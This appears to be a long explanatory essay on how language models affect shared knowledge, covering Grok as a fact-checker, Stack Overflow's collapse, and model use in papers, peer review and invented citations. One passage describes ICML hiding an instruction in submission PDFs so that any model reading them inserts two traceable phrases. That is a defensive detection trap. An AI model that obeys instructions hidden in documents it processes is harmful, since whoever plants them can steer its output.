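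In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied nearly 1.7 million requests that X users made to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, and in 14 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, each bot agreed with human fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. That accuracy is respectable for difficult posts, but people who ask different bots will often get different answers.

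Their study also contains the best evidence for the hopeful case. Both models, built by companies with different interests, rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, even though Musk owns one of them, Grok, and had complained about its politics. However, Republicans and Democrats in a survey responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, which limits Grok's use as a referee.

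### One owner, many answers

The main objection to relying on a few models is that an owner can change what everyone reads at once. CJR cites a *New York Times* analysis as evidence that Musk has altered Grok's responses one by one. In one case the *Times* documented, a user asked Grok in July 2025 to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered low birth rates.

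The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but some answers on social issues had moved left. Musk could evidently change a particular answer quickly, but had less control over the model's politics as a whole. Grok's low ratings of Grokipedia's articles are consistent with this, since xAI produces both and would presumably have made the ratings higher if it controlled all of Grok's judgments.

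Relying on a few models also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose three reference works are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same question only 2.8 per cent of the time, so following the majority is much more reliable than trusting a single work. If all three copy from the same source, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and comparing them doesn't help. Real models are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

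Readers of a generated article also can't see what people disagreed about. Mohammadi and Yasseri argue that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation", while Grokipedia hides it inside the model. Wikipedia's slant towards socially liberal politicians is a real fault, but anyone who suspects it can read the discussion page, see which sources editors rejected and reopen the argument. Grokipedia's log shows what Grok accepted or refused, sometimes with a reason, but the model writes the reasons and the log has proved unreliable.

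Owners could fix part of this by publishing their models' instructions. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. The company then started publishing those instructions, which let reporters compare versions. Published instructions do not reveal changes made through training, which outsiders can detect only by repeatedly asking the same questions and keeping the answers.

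## The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers were among the first to replace a public reference with chatbots. Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. The site had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT, but language models are the most likely cause of most of the later collapse. The old answers are still online, but people have almost stopped adding new ones where others can read and correct them.

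### What the site produced

On Stack Overflow, one person posts a problem and others suggest solutions. Readers vote the solutions up or down and point out mistakes in comments. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) describes how someone with the same problem two years later would find the answer along with its date, the objections to it and perhaps a warning that it had stopped working in version 3.

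Stack Overflow's archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Its Creative Commons licences let anyone reuse the text if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms, and AI developers used a great deal of it. Han, Kim and colleagues note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) that Meta's LLaMA model and models trained on a public collection called The Pile learned partly from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The site's volunteers therefore helped train programs that now answer questions in their place.

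### Counting the questions

Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow with the Data Explorer, a tool for querying the site's database. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported counts in early August 2026, as did KIberblick in late October.

| Month | Questions, as counted in August 2026 | Questions, as counted in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | not reported | 109,120 |
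| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | | 969 |

The usual query leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count tends to shrink over time. In mid-August, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reported 1,304 questions for July 2026, which is between the two figures in the table. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true decline is probably steeper than the counts show. Stack Overflow (2017) reported over 8,000 questions on a typical day, while the surviving questions from that year average fewer than 6,000 a day. Quiet weekends probably explain part of that gap, and deletion the rest.

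The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 went up between August and October, which deletion can't explain. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the earlier copy of the database may have been incomplete.

Other published counts for December 2025 differ too. Tangermann's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* gives 3,607 questions, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862. Deletions between the two queries could explain the difference. A much higher figure, 6,866, probably includes deleted questions, which are also available in the Data Explorer. *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) prints a query that counts them. If the higher figure does include them, nearly half of the month's questions were soon deleted.

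The lowest figure was a mistake. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300, apparently by treating the first few days of January as a whole month. PPC Land counted 2,910 questions for all of that January.

### The decline before ChatGPT

The monthly number of questions had almost halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* traces the decline to 2014, when moderators became more efficient at closing questions and removing those they considered poor. Its author stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, received no response or were downvoted without explanation.

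Moderators had a reason to be strict, since an archive is easier to search when it has one good page per problem instead of fifty poor ones. Moderation aside, jpluimers points out that people had already asked many of the basic questions, that few new programming languages had become popular, and that much discussion had moved to GitHub, where programmers store and review code. To the extent that people asked less because they could find an existing answer, the decline in questions was a sign of success.

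But the supply of answers was also weakening, and ChatGPT came too late to have caused that. Graphs by jpluimers show more than one answer per question until about 2018 and less than one from 2020. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for programmers working with a cryptocurrency platform, users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9 per cent in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026).

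These older problems can't explain the collapse. Between the 2014 peak and November 2022, the number of questions fell by about 7 per cent a year. The decline from the pandemic high of April 2020 was faster, at 18 per cent a year, but at that rate the site would still have received about 51,000 questions in September 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, the decline has averaged 71 per cent a year.

Some of this may be an indirect effect. When people ask less, there is less reason for experts to visit, and slower answers give the next person another reason to use a chatbot. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 in 2025, while questions fell from 8,316 to 873 a year. (A downturn in the cryptocurrency market also began in 2022, so models may not be the only cause there.)

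### What the causal studies compared

To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers have to estimate how many questions people would have asked without it. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs made an early, influential estimate in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. They subtracted the change on those sites from the change on Stack Overflow, a method called difference-in-differences, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts by 16 per cent. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the version they published in 2024 put the reduction at 25 per cent within six months, with the largest drops in posts about the most popular programming languages.

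In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compare that estimate with later ones, including one for Stack Overflow by Xue and colleagues and two for Reddit, a large network of discussion forums. Gao and Hahn made one of the Reddit estimates, and Burtch and colleagues made the other. Ibrahim and Zaki also add their own estimate for Reddit.

| Study | Site studied | Comparison | Estimated change |
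|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023 version) | Stack Overflow | Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums | −16% |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024 version) | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Xue and colleagues (2026) | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average, up to −28% over time |
| Han and colleagues | Stack Overflow, 30 languages | The site's own earlier trend | −80% after three years |
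| Gao and Hahn (2025) | 17 Reddit advice communities | Same communities a year earlier | −8% |
| Burtch and colleagues (2024) | Reddit developer communities | Same communities a year earlier | No decline |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5% |

The estimates for Stack Overflow differ partly because they cover different periods. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's surveys rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. A fall of 25 per cent in the first six months is therefore compatible with a fall of 80 per cent after three years. However, Han and colleagues have no comparison site, so their estimate also includes the effects of Stack Overflow's other problems after November 2022.

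Ibrahim and Zaki show how easily an existing trend can look like an effect of ChatGPT. Posts in Reddit communities that answer idle questions, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell 18.3 per cent relative to hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, with a p-value of 0.002. But those communities had already been shrinking by about 18 per cent a year relative to the same hobby communities. They also repeated their whole analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and found apparent effects as large as the published ones.

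This criticism weakens the early estimates for Stack Overflow but does not overturn them. Even at 18 per cent a year, the site's earlier decline would have amounted to less than 10 per cent in six months. That decline could explain all of the 25 per cent only if the comparison sites had been growing quickly.

The best evidence that models caused much of the decline is the kind of question that disappeared. Han and colleagues found that programming languages with more questions before ChatGPT, which gave models more material to learn from, tended to lose questions faster. Within Python, the most popular language on the site, the loss of easy questions was concentrated in well-covered topics. Strict moderation does not obviously explain why either pattern began in late 2022. Across languages, though, earlier question volume explains only 23 per cent of the variation in how fast questions declined.

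### Whether new kinds of questions survived

At first it seemed that people might keep using the site for problems that models couldn't solve. Neha Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that "the space that remains is where problems haven’t been solved before". She and Simin Li had analysed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, calling a question novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9 per cent, or 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, 40.9 per cent of questions were novel.

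The rise in novel questions can't have lasted, because the increase alone was larger than the total of 969 questions that the site received in September 2026. The percentages imply that people asked about 43,000 novel questions a month before ChatGPT. Even if all 969 questions were novel, that would be a fall of about 98 per cent.

Han and colleagues' findings on difficulty need the same caution. They had a language model sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty, after checking it against human ratings. Advanced questions rose from 15 per cent of the total to 53.8 per cent three years after ChatGPT's release, and basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7 per cent. But the total number of questions collapsed. If Python is typical of the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025.

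The remaining space Sharma described therefore probably reflected the limits of early chatbots. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66 per cent of AI users reported using coding agents, which can read and change a programmer's project. An agent can examine an unusual combination of tools directly, whereas a stranger on a forum has to work from a description.

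### The ban on generated answers

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. The answers took seconds to produce and looked plausible, but many were wrong, and volunteers had to check them. The ban did not keep out all model-written text. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) reports that words typical of models became more common on parts of the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow.

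In 2023 the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing answers merely because they suspected a model had written them. It believed too many of these suspicions were wrong. Many moderators protested with a strike, which ended on August 2, 2023.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. A false accusation can drive away someone who was trying to help, but moderators who had to prove each error would fall behind. Code is easier to test than most writing because another programmer can run it, but code that runs correctly on one example can still be insecure or fail on another.

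Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the strike and later policy changes interrupt the data series, so researchers cannot attribute all of the site's decline after 2022 to models.

The ban was still in force when the company introduced AI Assist, its own chatbot, in December 2025. The two policies are compatible as long as the chatbot's replies stay out of the public archive, though some users found them hypocritical.

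### Selling access to the archive

Language models have been better for the company than for its public site. It signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 and now sells access to its archive for training and improving models. In an October 2026 reply reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community wrote that critics had confused "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge and of the company. The head of community also promoted a product for businesses' internal knowledge but gave no figure for licensing income.

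Reddit's income gives a rough idea of the market for data licensing. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from licensing data in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow is probably in a weaker bargaining position, because its licences already let others reuse the text and it has very little new material to sell. It can still charge for convenient access, as Wikimedia does.

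### What happens to the answers now

A programmer who asks a chatbot usually gets an answer faster, and nobody closes the question as a duplicate. The drawbacks mostly affect other people. KIberblick describes a team in which five people ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers. Nobody else can vote on those answers or add a comment when a new version breaks them.

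For many easy questions, this loss is small. The archive already explains how to write a loop in Python, and another explanation would add little. But easy questions also brought in newcomers, some of whom later answered other people's questions. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint by Du and colleagues on seven Stack Exchange sites. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed.

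By contrast, a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate over 17 months, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The two studies cover different sites and measure departure differently, so both may be right. A site that loses its experts and fails to keep its beginners would find it very hard to recover.

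Models may also do worse on technologies that appeared after people stopped adding to the archive, but the evidence for this is indirect. Han and colleagues found that the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew almost nineteenfold after ChatGPT's release, though only to 0.15 per cent. This could mean that models couldn't answer them, but any popular new product will generate more questions. The researchers also cite earlier findings that models do worse on rare programming languages, but a rare language isn't necessarily new, and new languages may be well documented. A direct test would give a model similar tasks for older and newer tools, with and without access to their documentation.

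Access to documentation could make a large difference, because a model that can look things up doesn't need to have learned them in training. According to PPC Land, Google now offers a service that lets AI assistants search an index of about 40 million documents, renewed every 24 hours. But documentation mainly explains how software should work. Stack Overflow was especially useful when software did something its makers hadn't expected, and users can only report such failures after they occur.

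Public issue trackers, where users report faults to a project's developers, preserve some of that experience. So does Reddit, where Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline in advice communities, including one for technical support. They also tested whether machine-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones. The share of such posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, too little to hide even the smallest decline earlier researchers reported for Reddit. Perhaps people go there partly for company, which Burtch and colleagues suggest protects such communities. But a Reddit thread is a conversation, and nobody has to turn it into a lasting answer. Discussions on Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram are even harder for outsiders to find.

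In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83 per cent of developers said they searched online for answers and 70 per cent asked an AI. For specific answers, they also trusted colleagues, existing code and documentation. Sixty-four per cent visited the site less often for simple questions, while 16 per cent visited more often to check the source of an AI's answer. The survey probably overstates how often programmers in general check AI answers this way, since people who use the site are more likely to take part.

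Researchers also lose a public record. RedMonk, an analyst firm, gets half the data for its programming language ranking from Stack Overflow, according to Techzine. Stack Overflow now gets so few questions that the ranking increasingly reflects who still uses the site.

Stack Overflow is testing a public exchange where AI agents can share solutions and verify one another's. This could preserve answers that would otherwise stay in private chats, if the agents test them and record which software versions they used. For now, the fullest record of programmers' problems is probably in AI companies' chat logs, which often include the error, several attempted fixes and the user's report of whether they worked. The companies may be able to use these logs to improve their models, but a programmer with the same problem can't search them.

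## Scientific papers, peer review and invented citations

Unlike Stack Overflow, which gets too few new contributions, science gets more papers than its reviewers can check. In September 2026 researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, a free online archive of preprints (papers shared before peer review), about twice as many as two years earlier. Language models now help with the wording of most biomedical papers, and a small but growing number of papers cite works that don't exist. The scientific record has clearly grown, and its references have become slightly less reliable, but there is little direct evidence on whether its findings have too.

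### How science keeps a common record

A researcher with a new finding writes a paper and sends it to a journal or conference. An editor then sends it out for peer review, in which a few experts judge its methods and reasoning. These reviewers are mostly unpaid and seldom repeat the analysis. After publication, other researchers cite the paper to support their own claims and may try to replicate the result by repeating the work. If the paper turns out to be fraudulent or badly wrong, the journal can retract it by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it.

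Machine text puts the most strain on review, because every submission, good or bad, takes an expert's time. Even arXiv, which has no peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen papers. Boboris (2026) wrote in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then doubled again in the next two years.

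### Estimating model use from marker words

Researchers can estimate how many papers people wrote with help from models without judging any single paper. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They projected each word's earlier trend forward to 2024 and compared the projection with the share of abstracts that contained the word. If human writing had stayed on trend, the difference is the minimum share of abstracts processed with a model.

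One word gave an excess of 4.5 percentage points. Counting abstracts with at least one of many rarer marker words raised the lower bound on the share of model-edited abstracts to 11 per cent, and ten hand-picked words gave a similar result. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the headline figure later became 13.5 per cent. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the chosen words.

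Two of the same researchers and a colleague have since tried to turn this lower bound into an estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that any set of papers mixes those written with a model's help and those written without it:

observed share = (1 − m) × human share + m × model share

Here *m* is the proportion of papers written with some help from a model, and the other terms are the shares of papers that contain a marker word. Nobody knows the model share, but it can't be more than 1, so:

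m ≥ (observed share − human share) / (1 − human share)

In December 2025 half of all abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33 per cent expected from the old trend. The excess is 17 points, but the formula divides it by the 67 per cent of abstracts expected not to contain the word, so at least 25 per cent were model-assisted. This lower bound gets closer to the true share as the researchers add marker words, because nearly every model-assisted paper will contain at least one of them. But if they add too many, nearly every human-written paper will contain one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They therefore chose the set of words that gave the highest bound with an acceptably small margin of error. In simulations, this method came within two percentage points of the true share.

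Other studies cover more fields. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses the simple excess, and *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses Pangram's detector on computer science papers from arXiv.

| Papers | Period | Method | Estimated share with model help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Simple excess | At least 13.5% |
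| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Formula with many marker words | 31% |
| Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | Formula with many marker words | 68% |
| Biomedical papers, main text | December 2025 | Formula with many marker words | 89% |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | 2025 | Simple excess | 26.9% |
| Computer science review papers | 2023–2025 | Pangram | 20.0% |
| Other computer science papers | 2023–2025 | Pangram | 11.4% |

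The first two rows differ mostly because of the method, so the engineering figure is probably also far too low. The 89 per cent figure is the share of papers that show signs of a model's help somewhere, which may be a few polished sentences. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model in 68 per cent of discussion sections but only 32 per cent of methods sections, where authors record what they did.

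All these word-based estimates assume that people would have kept writing as they did before ChatGPT. The estimates are too high if researchers have picked up words from chatbots, and too low if they now avoid words known to be typical of models. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found some evidence of avoidance. They tracked 80 marker terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, and some became less common between 2024 and 2025. Surveys offer a rough check on the estimates. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70 per cent of researchers said they used models for writing.

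### More papers from each author

Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how much researchers' output rises once they start using models. They collected 2.1 million preprints, posted between January 2018 and June 2024, from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and the social science archive SSRN. They treated an author as a model user from the first abstract that showed signs of a model's help. They compared the author's submissions before and after that date with those of similar authors who showed no such signs. Model users' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN.

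The true effect may be smaller. Researchers can detect that an author has started using a model only when the author posts a paper, so the start date tends to fall in a productive period. People who expect to write more may also be more likely to try a model. On the other hand, the data end before models could search the literature and run analyses, and those abilities could save far more time than help with wording.

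The same researchers found the reversal described earlier, in which complex prose, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, became a bad sign in model-assisted papers. Promotional language showed the same pattern, as did the scores in 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Authors with weak results may rely on models more, so models may not have made good research worse.

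### Whether science is becoming narrower

AI could also change which questions scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers since 1980, of which a classifier identified 310,957 as using AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for others.

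The researchers measured breadth by converting each paper into 768 numbers that represent its subject, then calculating how widely samples of papers were spread. AI papers were spread 4.6 per cent less widely than the same number of other papers. They were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and the scientists who built on them engaged with one another 22 per cent less.

This evidence that science is narrowing is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, science as a whole could cover as wide a range of topics as before. Most of the AI papers also used older machine learning methods, such as image classifiers, rather than language models.

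At least one AI tool has drawn scientists towards neglected subjects. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not found a similar shift in early-stage drug development. If scientists using AI choose subjects that have data, a tool that supplies missing data can lead them to new subjects.

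Language models may have a more direct effect through the papers they recommend. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from three companies using the real titles and abstracts of 120 papers on one machine learning technique. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers hid the citation counts and replaced the authors' names so that models couldn't just favour famous authors.

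The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23 and 30 per cent of each model's citations. Random choice would have given them 15.6 per cent, which is above 10 per cent because some papers are cited more often than others by chance. The papers cited most were also mostly the same across models. Even the best mixture of models left 55 per cent of the excess concentration, so using several companies' models would only partly solve the problem.

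Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their combined choices looked random. That could mean the models share an arbitrary taste, or that they apply a consistent standard of quality that the experts don't. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the sample is weak evidence of how experts in general choose. When the researchers removed the ten-paper limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

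Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of broader reading. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 per cent more often, relative to those who came through Google. Authors who used models also cited slightly newer and less-cited work. These results are compatible with the experiment, because a model can lead each author to unfamiliar papers while making different authors' reading lists more alike.

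### Machine-written peer reviews

Reviewers use models too. Bradley Emi of Pangram analysed all of the roughly 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and their reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), he reported that the company's detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully machine-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but when the company ran it on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector classified none as fully machine-generated.

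Each paper had about four reviews. If the machine-generated ones were spread at random, about 61 per cent of papers would have received at least one, and 20 per cent two or more. Editors ask for several reviews because reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Models often do make the same mistakes, so two reviews from similar models offer less protection. Machine-generated reviews were longer and gave higher scores, which suggests that some reviewers let the model judge the paper as well as write the review.

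The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a method for detecting banned use of language models that produces almost no false accusations. For 2026 it assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One policy banned models, and only reviewers who had said they would accept the ban were assigned to it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a model could read but a person would not see. It told the model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance that an honest reviewer would be given a particular pair and happen to use it is less than one in ten billion.

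The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and a person checked every case. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, but models may have written a larger share of ICML's reviews, because the organisers acted only on reviews covered by the ban, and the trap works only if someone gives the whole PDF to a model and copies the answer without removing the phrases.

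A machine-written review can still be useful, and many authors ask a model for criticism before they submit. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, points out that an editor can't tell whether such a review is good without redoing much of the review. If models' reviews were reliable enough to accept unchecked, a conference could generate them itself without going through a reviewer.

### Invented references and how researchers counted them

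Invented references are easier to count than most errors, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. There have been two large audits. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the first in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software took references from 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and compared each one with the record for its identifier. If the details didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title. The software was correct for 91 per cent of the references it flagged as fabricated.

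Of the 97.1 million references the researchers could check, 4,046 were invented, and these appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. In a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were invented, each tailored to the subject and credited to real urologists. But 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

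Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search, for instance because their titles are garbled, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models were in use as a baseline and counted only the excess. They can therefore estimate how many references are invented without proving that any particular one is.

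| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and notes that both found a rise. But Zhao's team estimated twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in one month as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. The main reason for the gap is probably that Topaz's software started from a reference's identifier, and a work that doesn't exist often has none. Topaz's figures are therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate is more complete, but it could include real sources that scholarly databases cover badly, if authors have cited more of them since 2023.

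Models probably caused most of the rise. Invented references were more common in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of model use, with a correlation of 0.44. They were also more common in papers by small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had previously published 62 per cent fewer papers than those on comparable papers. Most of the authors involved were probably careless rather than dishonest, since the typical affected paper has a few invented references among many real ones.

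Peer review catches few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 affected bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the unmatched references remained. Even reviewers who know language models well miss them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three of the main conferences in language-model research in 2024 and 2025, half of them from EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise at one conference from 3 confirmed cases in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the citations had a real paper's title but the wrong authors, an error that a search by title alone would miss.

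References were never fully reliable. Topaz's team cites earlier reviews that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals. A reader can usually find the right paper despite a wrong page number, but an invented reference has no evidence behind it. An invented reference can become harder to expose over time, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for papers that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

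### Mass-produced papers

A paper can add little to knowledge, or mislead, even if all its references are real. Public datasets make such papers easy to produce. NHANES, an American government health survey, offers free data on thousands of people's diets, blood tests and illnesses, and a model can quickly write the code to test for a link between one measurement and one disease. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, counted about four NHANES papers of this kind a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. They couldn't show that models wrote the papers, but the timing of the increase is consistent with that explanation.

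Suppose researchers test 20 nutrients against 50 diseases, and none of the 1,000 pairs has a real link. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone will make about 50 pairs appear linked. If each of these becomes a separate paper, a reviewer of any one will find correct arithmetic and a significant result, but no sign of the roughly 950 tests that found nothing.

Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, can also use models to work faster. Topaz's team found two authors at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 invented references in total, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

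### What arXiv, conferences and journals have done

On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers (essays that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference had accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as quoted by 404 Media. Pangram's figures show more machine text in review papers than in others, which supports arXiv's choice of target. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that the rule doesn't cover most machine-generated papers.

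In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output. 404 Media's examples include invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that after the suspension, some authors will have to submit papers that have already passed peer review, typically three, before the restrictions end. Experts on research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

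Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79 per cent of invented references got past arXiv's moderators in data up to August 2025, before arXiv began threatening suspension. A similar audit of papers from after May 2026 could test whether the threat has helped. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, because authors can now use software to find invented references and replace them with real papers they haven't read.

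On October 1, 2026, arXiv went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI tools can answer a question in days instead of months. Avasthi describes the drawback fairly, but without a limit, a few very productive people could take up much of the volunteers' time.

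Submissions to arXiv didn't fall in the first month of its cap of two papers per author per month. It received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions might have risen even more without the cap, but it affects only the most prolific authors, so it can do little if most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two papers.

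Conferences have differed mainly in how much evidence they require. ICLR said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed model use or invented references, but would use detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, relied more on a detector for its 2026 position papers, after several analyses of the detector's accuracy. It announced that it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 per cent, and request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. ICLR's approach lets more machine-written papers through, but gives accused authors something specific to dispute.

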